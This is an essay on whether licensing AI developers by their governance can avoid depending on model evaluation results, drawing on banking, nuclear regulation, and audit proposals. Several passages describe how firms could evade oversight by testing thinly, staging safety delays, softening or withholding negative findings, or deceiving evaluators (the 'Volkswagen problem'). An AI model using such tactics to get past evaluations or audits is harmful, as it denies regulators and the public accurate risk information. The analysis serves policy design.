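# Whether an AI developer's governance can be judged apart from how it handles evaluation results

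## The claim, and what a licence based on governance would examine

Governance-based licensing is a proposed form of regulation for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A company would need official permission to develop or release its most capable models, and that permission would depend on the company's fitness rather than on each model passing a test. The idea borrows from banking, where a regulator checks the honesty and competence of the people behind a new bank before the bank can take deposits. An official examining an AI developer would similarly have to judge whether the firm would act if it learned that its next model was dangerous, even if acting meant losing months of sales.

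A firm learns such things mostly by testing its models. According to one challenge to governance-based licensing, the examiner can therefore answer the question only by looking at what the firm did with bad test results in the past. The licence would then depend on test results, even though its designers wanted to avoid that.

### Tests, frameworks and fitness

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do (its capability) or tends to do (its propensity). The developer or an outsider may run it. For example, an evaluation might measure how often a model breaks into a practice computer network or how often it deceives the person it works for. A worrying result is an evaluation finding, or a warning someone raises during testing, that gives the developer a reason to delay, restrict or stop.

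Many developers have said in advance what they would do with such a result, in published policies called safety frameworks. These state which dangers the developer tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve of them. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the firm promises stronger protection. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework, for instance, rates a model "High" for biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have cut the risk far enough. The frameworks began as voluntary documents. By August 2026, three US states had passed laws about them and Congress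 was still considering its own measures, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

The other model for an AI licence is the fit-and-proper test, a regulator's check that a firm is soundly run and its leaders are honest and competent. In draft guidelines, the EU's securities and banking authorities, ESMA and EBA (2026), propose that the people who run a bank should have knowledge, skills, experience, good repute, honesty, integrity and independence of mind. Their reason is that, in the financial crisis, boards that failed to challenge managers contributed to "excessive and imprudent risk-taking".

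In Britain the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies the test to firms as well as individuals. Its considerations, listed in *COND 2.5 Suitability*, include whether the board has the right range of skills and, where appropriate, non-executive members, and whether the firm has installed robust reporting systems. The FCA also considers the firm's conduct, including whether it has been open and co-operative with regulators, and whether it has broken rules before and "flouted or ignored" a code in doing so. If the firm has had to supply information, the FCA considers how it complied.

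Even in banking, character is only part of the assessment. Under the international standards of the Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors, the licensing authority also reviews a new bank's risk management, internal controls and projected financial condition, including its capital. Once the bank is running, supervisors review its stress test results. A proposal to license AI developers "the way we license banks" therefore draws on a system that combines judgements of people with numbers about the business.

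### From licensing the model to licensing the firm

The AI version of the idea goes back at least to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by people from AI companies, universities and think tanks. The paper described two licences. For a deployment licence, a developer would have to meet safety standards before releasing a model widely, much as a drug maker must test a drug before selling it. Evaluation was central to those standards. The developer would assess the model's dangerous capabilities (could it help design a biochemical weapon?) and its controllability (does it reliably do what its user or developer intends?). Depending on the results, the developer would release the model freely, release it with safeguards or withhold it.

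The development licence, which a firm would need to build such models, had conditions of a different type. The examples were about the organisation: security good enough to stop theft of the model, registers of risks and safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. The paper notes in a footnote that for either licence "one could license either the activity or the entity", but does not choose between them.

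Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI work, and they worried that rules might become fixed too early or favour large incumbents. When the paper came out, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a personal view that supported some licensing but recommended legal liability alongside it, so that the licence would not become a "tick box" exercise. Experts at the time also supported checking both models and firms. In a survey of 51 experts that the white paper cites, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that leading labs should commission outside audits and adversarial testing of their models, and 87% supported outside audits of governance.

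Later writers separated the two licences. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) defined the product licence precisely, based on the US Food and Drug Administration. Under what they call approval regulation, a regulator requires a firm to run tests before its next step and uses the data to decide whether the firm may take it. They doubted that a simple version would suit frontier AI, because the regulated product is hard to define, the probability of many possible harms cannot be estimated, and several parties share in building and running one system. Such doubts make it attractive to regulate the firm instead of the model, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed.

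### The argument and its weak points

The challenge to a licence of that kind runs as follows.

1. To decide whether a developer is fit for a licence, an examiner has to judge its safety culture.
2. Safety culture shows only in choices that cost the firm something.
3. At an AI developer, choices of that kind are mostly responses to worrying results.
4. So the examiner needs evaluation evidence.

Safety culture here means the shared habits and priorities that determine how people in an organisation act when safety conflicts with speed or profit. Regulators have used the term longest in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* defines it as values and behaviours that come from a collective commitment to put safety above competing goals.

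An examiner should consider a firm's culture as well as its organisation chart and policies, partly because firms can abandon their policies. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses each of the three leading developers of having "walked back or worked around" its own safety commitments within two years. ARI campaigns for federal rules and so has an interest in making this accusation, but nobody disputes that a firm can rewrite a policy it wrote for itself. The nuclear record also supports examining culture. The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) reports that weak safety cultures had caused incidents or made them worse, and it names perceived production pressure among the causes. At one plant, security officers slept in a "ready room" during their shift, which presumably no written procedure allowed.

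Yet the same document is awkward for the claim that a licence has to rest on a judgement of culture. It covers applicants for licences as well as holders, and it states that the commission cannot enforce it against licensees. American nuclear regulators expect a good culture and look for signs of a bad one in inspections, but they don't make culture a binding condition through this policy. A defender of governance-based licensing can say that AI regulators should likewise license on structure and encourage culture. But the NRC also reviews the reactor, so it has a great deal of physical evidence to fall back on if it misjudges the people. An examiner who has agreed not to make the licence depend on tests of the model has given up that fallback, and the less the licence covers the product, the more it depends on judging the firm correctly.

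People who favour testing every model see no need to judge a developer's culture, because a regulator that sees the test data and holds a veto can stop a dangerous release by a reckless firm as easily as one by a careful firm. In practice, though, reputation also affects product approval. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug company with a stream of future products has strong reasons to behave well in front of its regulator, since good standing can bring approval sooner and make it more likely.

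The step about costly choices is well supported, up to a point. The NRC lists nine traits of a positive culture and says they matter "particularly in goal conflict situations", when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost. An NRC newsletter (2014) includes the question for employees, "Is the organization's priority safety or production?" When the two do not conflict, a careful firm and a careless one may look much alike. But the NRC says "particularly", not "only", and several of the nine traits, such as respectful treatment of colleagues and a habit of learning, can be seen without such a conflict. An assessor can also grade what a firm has written about its culture without waiting for a hard choice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework 75% on the criterion of "a strong risk culture" because the text mentions building risk-aware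 practices into daily work. That grade does not show whether the staff follow those practices.

The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from costly choices to worrying results. Delaying a release by two months to investigate a bad evaluation is a costly choice, and easy to spot. But a developer also makes costly choices that no test result prompted. It spends money on security that customers never see, gives safety researchers computing time that could have gone to improving the product, or turns down a contract. The NRC newsletter also observes that conflicts between goals arise at all levels of an organisation, and that each employee may face a version of them. An examiner who could find enough such choices could learn a good deal about the culture without reading any evaluation reports. The premise is qualified by "mostly", but the conclusion follows only if "mostly" is close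 to "always", or if choices about test results are far more revealing than the rest.

### What the examiner would have to see

The term "evaluation evidence" in the conclusion is vague, which causes much of the disagreement. An examiner might receive three kinds of evidence, and banking has a rough equivalent of each.

| Evidence | At an AI developer | Nearest equivalent in bank regulation |
|---|---|---|
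| Structural: facts that an examiner can establish without any test result | Board powers, reporting lines, staffing, security, contracts, written policies | Skills of the board, non-executive members, reporting systems |
| Handling: the record of what the firm did with a worrying result | Who heard about it, who decided, what they decided and how fast | Openness with regulators, past breaches and the manner of compliance |
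| Result: the content of the test result itself | The success rate on a hacking test | Projected capital, outcomes of stress tests |

A safety framework is structural evidence, since anyone can read it before any tests are run. The minutes of the meeting at which managers applied it to a particular model are handling evidence, and outsiders rarely see them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that public information seldom reveals whether "negative findings were softened or withheld", and they want independent auditors to have access to governance records and to interview staff. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture periodically, because these change slowly, and again whenever a new release or a serious incident warranted it. Those extra reviews would fall at about the times when the firm had just made an expensive decision.

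An older paper, *Auditing large language models* (2023), distinguishes governance audits, which look at a company's processes, from model audits, which look at a system's performance, and concludes that they give effective assurance only when coordinated. Its reason is that an auditor of processes cannot foresee every risk that a system will pose in use, so somebody has to look at the system. That reason has little to do with culture, so the paper supports joint auditing in general, but not the narrower point that an examiner needs test results to judge the firm's character.

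How much a governance licence relies on evaluations depends on what evidence the examiner needs. On the most demanding reading, the examiner needs the evaluation result itself. A two-week delay may be prudent after a borderline score but reckless after a model has coached an amateur through making a pathogen, and nobody can tell which it was from the length of the delay. If that is right, the licensing office needs people who can interpret evaluations, and the licence starts to look like approval regulation.

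On a milder reading, the examiner relies only on the record of the firm's response. This can work where the firm set its threshold beforehand, because the examiner can check whether the model crossed it and whether the firm did what it had promised in its framework, without examining the score itself. It works less well where the threshold is unclear. Three of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison had no capability thresholds, and Microsoft's framework uses qualitative ones to leave room for judgement. In a disputed case, someone at the firm will have argued that the result did not cross the threshold, and the examiner will have to look at the result to judge whether that argument had merit.

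On the least demanding reading, the firm must prove only that it tested competently. Bank supervisors similarly evaluate the work of a bank's internal auditors, and hardly anyone would say that this turns a fit-and-proper test into something else. If the examiner has to establish nothing more, the challenge barely weakens the case for governance-based licensing. But competent testing is harder to prove than it sounds. Carpenter and Ezell stress how visible drug testing is: the regulator has a record of the molecule, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians all take part in the trials. By contrast, an AI developer can run an evaluation on its own machines, and no outsider will know unless somebody inside talks or an auditor has access.

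### What a written policy and a delay are worth

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the challenge puts so much weight on handling evidence. Suppose an examiner has to assess 200 firms, 100 careful and 100 careless, and cannot tell them apart. Any one firm then has a 50% chance of being careful.

Now suppose the examiner asks for a written safety policy. Because a policy takes little effort to write, 95 of the careful firms have one, as do 80 of the careless firms. Of the 175 firms with a policy, 95 are careful, or about 54%, so the examiner learns almost nothing by asking for one.

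Next, suppose that every firm gets a worrying result, and that 60 of the careful firms delay their release while only 15 of the careless ones do. Of the 75 firms that delay, 60, or 80%, are careful. How far each fact shifts the estimate depends on the ratio between the two groups' rates. Careful firms are about 1.2 times as likely as careless ones to have the policy, and four times as likely to delay.

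The same figures also give structural evidence some support. Five careful firms and 20 careless ones lack a written policy, so the chance that a firm is careful drops to 20% if it has no policy. Asking for the policy is therefore quite a good way to find careless firms, though a poor way to find careful ones. Structural facts can also be combined. Eight facts, each as weak as the policy, would together bring the estimate to about 80%, the same as one delay, if they were independent of one another. In a real firm they seldom are, because one capable compliance lawyer can supply a policy, a committee, a reporting line and a risk register in the same quarter.

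A delay can also become weaker evidence over time. It helps distinguish careful firms from careless ones because delaying hurts the firm. Once firms know that examiners reward delays, some careless ones will stage them, perhaps by announcing a safety pause for a product that was late anyway. If 45 careless firms delay where 15 did before, a delay raises the estimate only to 57%, hardly more than the policy does. And 40 of the careful firms released on schedule, some perhaps because they had investigated the warning properly and found a fault in the test. An examiner who looks only at delays would lower the estimate for those firms to 32%. To treat them fairly, the examiner needs to know their reasons, which means seeing more of the record and possibly the result.

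The calculation assumed that every firm had a worrying result to respond to, but such results may be rare. If one firm in five gets one between licence reviews, the examiner has no response to study at the other four and must rely on policies and organisation charts. A new company applying for its first licence may have no history at all. Smaller warnings would help, and the examiner could look for them in the incident registers that Anderljung and colleagues proposed as a licence condition. But firms usually give up little by heeding a small warning, so the examiner learns less from their response.

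Poor testing does more damage to the scheme than rarity does, because a firm that tests badly may have no worrying result to respond to. Suppose that 20 of the 100 careful firms and 20 of the 100 careless firms have built a dangerous model. The careful firms test thoroughly and 18 of the 20 discover the danger, while the careless firms test thinly and only six of the 20 do. Leaving false alarms aside, 82 careful firms and 94 careless firms have a clean record, so a clean record lowers the chance that a firm is careful from 50% to about 47%. Of the 24 firms with a worrying result, 18 are careful. If careful firms also build safer models, the effect shrinks or reverses, but the examiner cannot assume that they do. An examiner who counted a clean record in the applicant's favour might therefore be rewarding thin testing.

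So the examiner cannot interpret a firm's record, or the lack of one, without knowing whether the firm's tests could have found trouble. Much depends on elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of so that testers do not underrate it. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison commit the developer to elicitation. An outsider with enough skill, time and access to the model can check this work, but Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that a shallow audit risks "a sense of false assurance". Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the firm only at the highest level.

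## A proposal to regulate the firm and not the model

The fullest case for regulating the firm is Ball and Ramakrishnan's (2025) *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They argue that a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, should apply to large developers and not to particular models or uses. Ball, a policy analyst, had sketched the idea three months earlier in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025). He proposed that developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies in exchange for protection from some lawsuits. He preferred overseeing the company to overseeing the model because models change almost weekly. An overseer of the company could also examine its unreleased models, research practices and internal processes.

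### Which firms the law would cover

The Carnegie paper is mostly about the trigger, the condition that brings a developer under the law. Its main example of a bad trigger comes from SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on rough proxies for danger, but they think this one was already failing. OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, improved its answers by computing for longer on each question. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly fell below the threshold. Counting the operations is also hard. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, and whether a model is covered because another covered model designed its architecture.

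Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead use spending to decide which firms to regulate. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. They expect lawmakers to follow company spending more easily than changes in model design, and a high threshold spares start-ups. A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, but company and banking law already have ways to treat such subsidiaries as one firm, and so few firms could be covered that the trick would be obvious. The proposal would have a bigger gap if dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models made by small firms. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for that case.

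Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds only as a filter for choosing which models to test, with any restrictions depending on the test results. It also objects that the money spent on a model predicts performance even less well than computing power does. That objection matters less for a trigger based on a firm's total spending, because the trigger is meant to identify companies at the frontier rather than predict what any one model can do.

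The authors endorse no particular set of duties for covered firms and say they may disagree with each other about the details. A light law would require a firm to disclose its riskiest activities, including training, safety testing and the use of powerful models inside the company. A stricter one might require a written protocol for managing risk, a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, and independent safety auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest option they describe is nuclear-style regulation, with operating licences for each site, continuous inspection, security clearances and formal training for operators. A legislature could therefore build a governance licence on their trigger, but they do not argue for one.

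They justify looking at the firm by analogy with finance. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it.

### Three dangers that no model test reveals

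Ball and Ramakrishnan give three examples of risk that rules about models would miss. These examples are also a good test of the claim that nobody can judge a firm without evaluation evidence, because an examiner might be able to assess the risks from structural evidence alone, meaning facts about a firm that involve no test result.

Suppose first that a developer guards an algorithmic secret badly, such as an unpublished training method, and a foreign adversary steals it and builds powerful models of its own. An examiner can check most of the relevant safeguards without evaluations, by finding out who can open the code repositories, whether the firm logs access, and whether it separates its most sensitive work from the rest. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier developers that have lost AI research secrets to theft, and they warn that a company may protect its public service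 well and leave its internal systems exposed. Only the decision about how much protection is enough depends on evaluating models. A method that would let a small laboratory build a model capable of designing weapons needs far stronger protection than one that makes training slightly cheaper, and the firm finds out which it has partly by testing what the method produces.

Insider sabotage is an easier case. If a developer fails to vet its staff, an insider could sabotage its safety-critical systems. The examiner can read the vetting procedure, sample the personnel files and check whether one employee can alter a critical system alone. Evidence that a manager had ignored a warning about a colleague would be revealing, but it would have nothing to do with a model's test scores. This example counts against the premise that a developer's costly choices are mostly responses to worrying evaluation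 results.

The remaining example is a developer that secretly or opaquely abolishes a core internal safeguard. If the firm dissolved its safety committee, an examiner could find out by comparing this year's charter and minutes with last year's. But a firm can also keep the committee and stop listening to it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, uses the term "symbolic compliance" for governance structures that satisfy a regulator's expectations without materially changing what the firm does. A symbolic committee's records look just like a working committee's. To tell them apart, the examiner would ask whether the committee has ever stopped something that managers wanted. At an AI developer, this is often a release, and the dispute will often have been over test results.

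So structural evidence is a good guide to the risk of theft and sabotage, but a poor guide to whether safeguards are hollow. Its success with theft and sabotage matters a good deal, because *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists weak access controls among the failures that can make a catastrophe more likely, and notes that such organisational risks lie largely outside current model evaluations. A licence that covered only security and staffing would still be useful.

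Tests could reveal the dangers in other examples from the Carnegie paper, provided the tester tried the models together and not separately. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. A capable AI agent that knows nothing about pathogens might share a company's computers with a weaker model that knows about them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. Google's Big Sleep joined a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and the combination found a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues want company policies to ensure that such combinations get enough evaluation before release, so firm-based rules would lead to more testing here.

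The same holds for models that a developer uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that current rules mostly apply once a product reaches the market, so the most capable systems may stay where oversight is weakest. Regulating the firm would close that gap. But outsiders cannot test a model the firm has never released, so an examiner would depend more on the firm's own test results, or on special access to run new tests.

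### What happens if finding danger brings regulation

A law could apply to any developer whose model has a specified dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, instead of counting operations or dollars. Maldonado supports a move in this direction in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, and wants Congress to have a federal centre define frontier models by the capabilities that matter for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a trigger based on dangerous properties would backfire.

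1. The law covers a developer only if one of its models has a dangerous property.
2. The developer is usually best placed to discover the property, through its own tests.
3. Coverage costs the developer money and time.
4. A developer that looks and finds something therefore pays, and one that does not look avoids paying.
5. Developers look less, and disclose less of what they find.

The public then loses information it cannot easily get elsewhere. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect society to depend on the large developers' own investigations for the foreseeable future, even if independent testing grows a great deal.

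In a hypothetical case, a set of tests costs $2 million and has a one-in-five chance of revealing a dangerous property. Early knowledge saves the firm an average of $6 million in repairs and lawsuits, counting the cases where the tests find nothing, so testing is worth $4 million to the firm. If finding a dangerous property also brings the firm under rules that cost $40 million to obey, testing adds an average of $8 million in costs, which is one-fifth of $40 million. Testing then loses the firm $4 million on average, and a firm that cares only about money would stop testing. If the firm's spending determines whether the rules apply, the firm pays the $40 million whether it tests or not, and testing is worth $4 million again.

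The authors qualify this in a note, saying it might be reasonable to regulate any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities, if lawmakers define the trigger cautiously. The incentive to test also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the EU's AI Act, as Maldonado describes it, training above a set amount of computing creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and the developer can rebut it by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A developer seeking to rebut the presumption gains nothing by skipping tests, though it might gain by running weak ones.

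A spending trigger does not remove the problem for a licence that grades how firms handled worrying results. The licence would cover every large developer, but only those that found something would have a response to grade. Suppose the tests are the same as before and failing the examiner's review costs a firm $200 million. A careful firm with a 2% chance of failing expects to lose $0.8 million (one-fifth of 2% of $200 million), so testing is still worth $3.2 million to it. A careless firm with a 25% chance of failing expects to lose $10 million, so testing leaves it $6 million worse off. The licence would hardly affect the careful firm's willingness to test but would give the careless firm a good reason to stop, leaving the examiner without evidence of how the firms that most need examining handle worrying results.

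A regulator could make testing compulsory and punish concealment. If the careless firm faced a $20 million fine for not testing and an even chance that the regulator would notice, it would expect to lose $10 million by not testing, and would test after all. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) supports duties of this kind, including internal and independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. These duties would apply whether or not anyone had shown that a model was dangerous. The paper argues that without them, firms have a "perverse incentive" to keep dangers out of their records. It cites published legal advice warning companies that if an engineer reports a possible design fault by email, an opposing lawyer may later use the email in court.

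This reply works against a firm that runs no tests, but less well against one that runs poor tests, because a regulator can easily establish that a test took place but not that it was any good. Hiring outside evaluators does not solve this problem. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), outside organisations may have a reason to develop undemanding evaluations if companies prefer to work with organisations that offer them. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that outside assessors need a company's goodwill to get access to its next model, and may feel pressure to soften their reports. In the podcast conversation *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the "Volkswagen problem" of protecting safety evaluations from deception, an allusion to the carmaker that rigged its diesel engines to pass emissions tests.

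Punishing concealment also requires a clear duty to report. In 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* listed several reasons why test results might never reach the US government. Confirming a capability could be a crime, for example if the tester had to make a controlled substance, and there was no clear office to receive voluntary reports. The EU now obliges developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a duty that depends on a single definition and has an uncertain legal scope, so a regulator will struggle to punish a firm for not reporting an event that the duty may not cover.

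Compulsory testing is still much better than doing nothing about the incentive. But a regulator can enforce it only if its staff can read evaluations well enough to recognise a bad test. A licensing scheme that requires testing therefore gives up part of the separation between governance and test results.

### The trigger and the evidence

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a firm-based regime will have to address "many of the same issues as a model-based regulatory regime", and they do not promise that a developer's governance can be judged apart from how it handles evaluation results. To illustrate how disclosure might work, they suggest that a covered developer report at regular intervals whether it has discovered major new capabilities or dangerous new propensities in any system it is training, storing or deploying, and what tests and precautions it has used. Between reports, it would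 disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm.

They claim a more modest advantage. A law that requires disclosure for each new model has to define what counts as new, which is difficult because developers constantly adjust, combine and extend the models they have. Requiring the firm to report every few months on everything it runs avoids this problem. They acknowledge that dangerous capabilities would still be difficult to measure.

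The choice of what brings a developer under the law is therefore easy to confuse with the choice of what the regulator examines afterwards, although the two can vary independently.

| What triggers the law | What the regulator then examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of a model | Test results for that model | Transformer's scheme, with computing power as a filter for testing |
| A feature of a model | The firm's risky activities as a whole | A hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider: one model trained with 10^26 operations brings in the whole firm |
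| A feature of the firm | Structural evidence only | A governance licence with no use of evaluations |
| A feature of the firm | Structural evidence and test results | Ball and Ramakrishnan's disclosure duties |

The Carnegie paper's arguments about obsolete thresholds and perverse incentives are good arguments for a firm-based trigger, but they do not show that a regulator could do without test results once the firm is covered. The challenge to governance-based licensing therefore applies to the licence in the third row, not to the paper's main proposal. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples of theft and sabotage are only a partial defence of that licence.

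### Replies and later views

Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, cite the Carnegie paper and accept much of it. They call governance of the firm "a foundational layer rather than a standalone solution" and see three limits. It works poorly for models that anyone can download and modify, licensing may favour established companies, and compliance may become a formality. Google would be among the first companies covered, though these criticisms don't obviously serve its interests. The concern about established companies and Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that a high spending threshold protects small firms can both be right. The regime would exempt a start-up spending well below $1 billion but require a challenger about to cross that threshold to get a licence its older rivals already held.

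Ball and Ramakrishnan, with many others, later co-authored Brundage and colleagues' auditing proposal, although the paper states that authorship does not mean agreement with every claim. Its auditors would treat the whole company as the most important level of analysis. From the second of its four assurance levels upward, they would also rerun a sample of the company's evaluations and read its release checklists, escalation logs and records of decisions. In a sample conclusion, the auditors report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which combines evidence about the results with evidence about how the company handled them. The paper also notes that auditors need to know who wrote a document, and under what incentives, before they can decide how far to trust it, so a test report from a badly run firm is worth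 less than the same report from a well-run one.

Ball later took a more definite position than the one in the 2025 paper. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay for the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he proposed that government license private auditors to examine the leading developers. He disclosed in the essay that he would be joining OpenAI, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* describes his job as building a team to shape the company's policy on frontier AI. Ball still prefers regulating the firm to regulating the model, and he adds the reason that future models may learn continuously, so their internal numbers could change by the hour and differ for every user.

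Not everyone accepts the idea of auditors. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a reply to an earlier post by Ball, criticizes the debate for treating AI as one object when it is a system of layers on which different rules act differently. It counts licensed verifiers among the proposals that need closer scrutiny. Ball himself raises another objection, which he calls legitimate, that his auditors would merely check a company against standards it had written itself. He answers that nobody yet knows how to write excellent standards, that the leading developers are currently best placed to try, and that auditors working inside them would learn enough to help improve the standards.

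Even this modest audit requires evaluation evidence. To find out whether a firm kept the promises in its safety framework, the auditor would have to know what level of ability the model reached and what the firm did next.

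## Safety culture judged from surveys and documents: an oil platform and twelve AI frameworks

The challenge to governance-based licensing assumes that safety culture shows only in choices that require the firm to give something up. If that is wrong, an examiner could measure culture before any worrying result appears, by questioning staff or reading the firm's documents. Other dangerous industries have tried this. The term "safety culture" entered the nuclear industry through the International Atomic Energy Agency's assessment of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and researchers have since used staff surveys to measure it.

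### A survey before a blowout

Snorre A is a floating oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The Norwegian company Statoil, now Equinor, took it over in January 2003, and a safety culture survey took place there that year. On 28 November 2004, a crew pulling pipe out of a damaged well sucked gas up from the reservoir, and the gas was soon bubbling up through the sea around the platform. Lindberg, in *Blowout on Snorre A*, describes how helicopters evacuated most of the 216 people on board while 35 stayed to try to control the well. They stopped the gas the next morning by pumping heavy mud into the well. The regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, concluded that "only chance and favourable circumstances" had prevented a major accident.

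Antonsen compared the 2003 survey with the reports of two investigations into the blowout, in the 2009 paper *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?* and in *Assessing safety culture*. Staff had answered the survey on a five-point scale, and their answers did not predict what the investigators would find. *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) goes further and describes the relationship between the survey and the investigations as inverse.

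The regulator listed 28 breaches of its requirements, including poor risk assessments, too little involvement by managers and a failure to follow Statoil's own governing documents. Statoil then had a deeper analysis done with a university research unit. According to Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), reorganisation had left people unsure who was responsible for what, and "professional objections and critical questions" had not been welcome enough, which weakened the safety barriers. Safety culture surveys are supposed to detect problems of this kind.

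Even so, the crew's good score and the harsh verdict on the organisation could both have been correct. Of the 28 breaches, 21 happened on land during planning and only seven on the platform, so a survey of the people on board would have missed most of the people at fault. The culture may also have changed between the survey and the blowout, since Statoil was still integrating its new platform, although the earliest breach dated from more than a year before the accident. And the crew performed well in the crisis. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, blame a culture of "business performance optimization" for the blowout and credit the crew's imagination with the rescue.

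The investigators also knew that a blowout had occurred. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of Norwegian petroleum regulation, warns that investigators who explain an accident by "culture" may stop looking for its causes too early. It is also unknown how many breaches an equally thorough team would have found on a platform that had no blowout. Statoil reviewed other parts of its organisation and reported no similar weaknesses, which would be a useful comparison if someone outside the company had made it.

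Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues studied a case with a much shorter gap between survey and accident. A Dutch air force helicopter squadron took their survey in September 2013, and in October one of its helicopters hit a light post with its rotor while taxiing. The survey was more careful than a five-point scale. For each of 28 items, respondents read five neutrally worded descriptions of behaviour, in random order, and picked the one closest to their own workplace. Thirty-one of the squadron's 76 members replied, and they described a mature culture in which crews were open with each other and balanced safety well against the mission. The accident investigators found that the co-pilot had noticed the light post but not mentioned it, and that a similar accident had happened three years before.

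Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues matched the investigators' findings to the survey items themselves, and some of their gradings are severe. For example, they graded the co-pilot's irritation with a ground marshaller as "pathological", the lowest of five levels of maturity, though a brief incident in one cockpit is weak evidence about a squadron of 76 people.

Both studies also began with an accident. They show that people can honestly describe a good culture shortly before an accident in which investigators find a bad one. But this kind of research leaves out platforms and squadrons with good surveys and no accident, so two such cases cannot show that surveys predict badly, let alone that they predict the opposite of the truth. To learn how often a good survey precedes such an accident, researchers have to survey many workplaces and then track their accidents.

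### Sixty-three nuclear plants

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, surveyed safety culture across the American nuclear power industry. Two of them worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and one for the industry's own safety body. Between June and August 2010, they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each plant to answer an online survey. They got 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97% of the operating plants, with a response rate of 48%. The final version had 60 statements, such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", and people rated their agreement on a seven-point scale.

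The researchers averaged the answers at each site and compared the averages with the site's record in 2010 and again in 2011. A correlation of −1 would mean a higher survey score always went with proportionally less trouble, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Measure of trouble at the plant | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
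| Inspection findings with a cultural or organisational cause | −0.39 | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Allegations made to the NRC by site staff | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Staff injuries | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

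Across all eleven measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The 2011 figures matter more for an examiner because they cover events after the survey. The 2010 figures cover the whole calendar year, so some of the shutdowns and bad inspections happened before people answered, and a worker whose plant has just failed an inspection may well think less of its culture. The 2011 figures aren't conclusive either, since a plant that was struggling in 2010 was probably still struggling a year later, whatever its staff thought.

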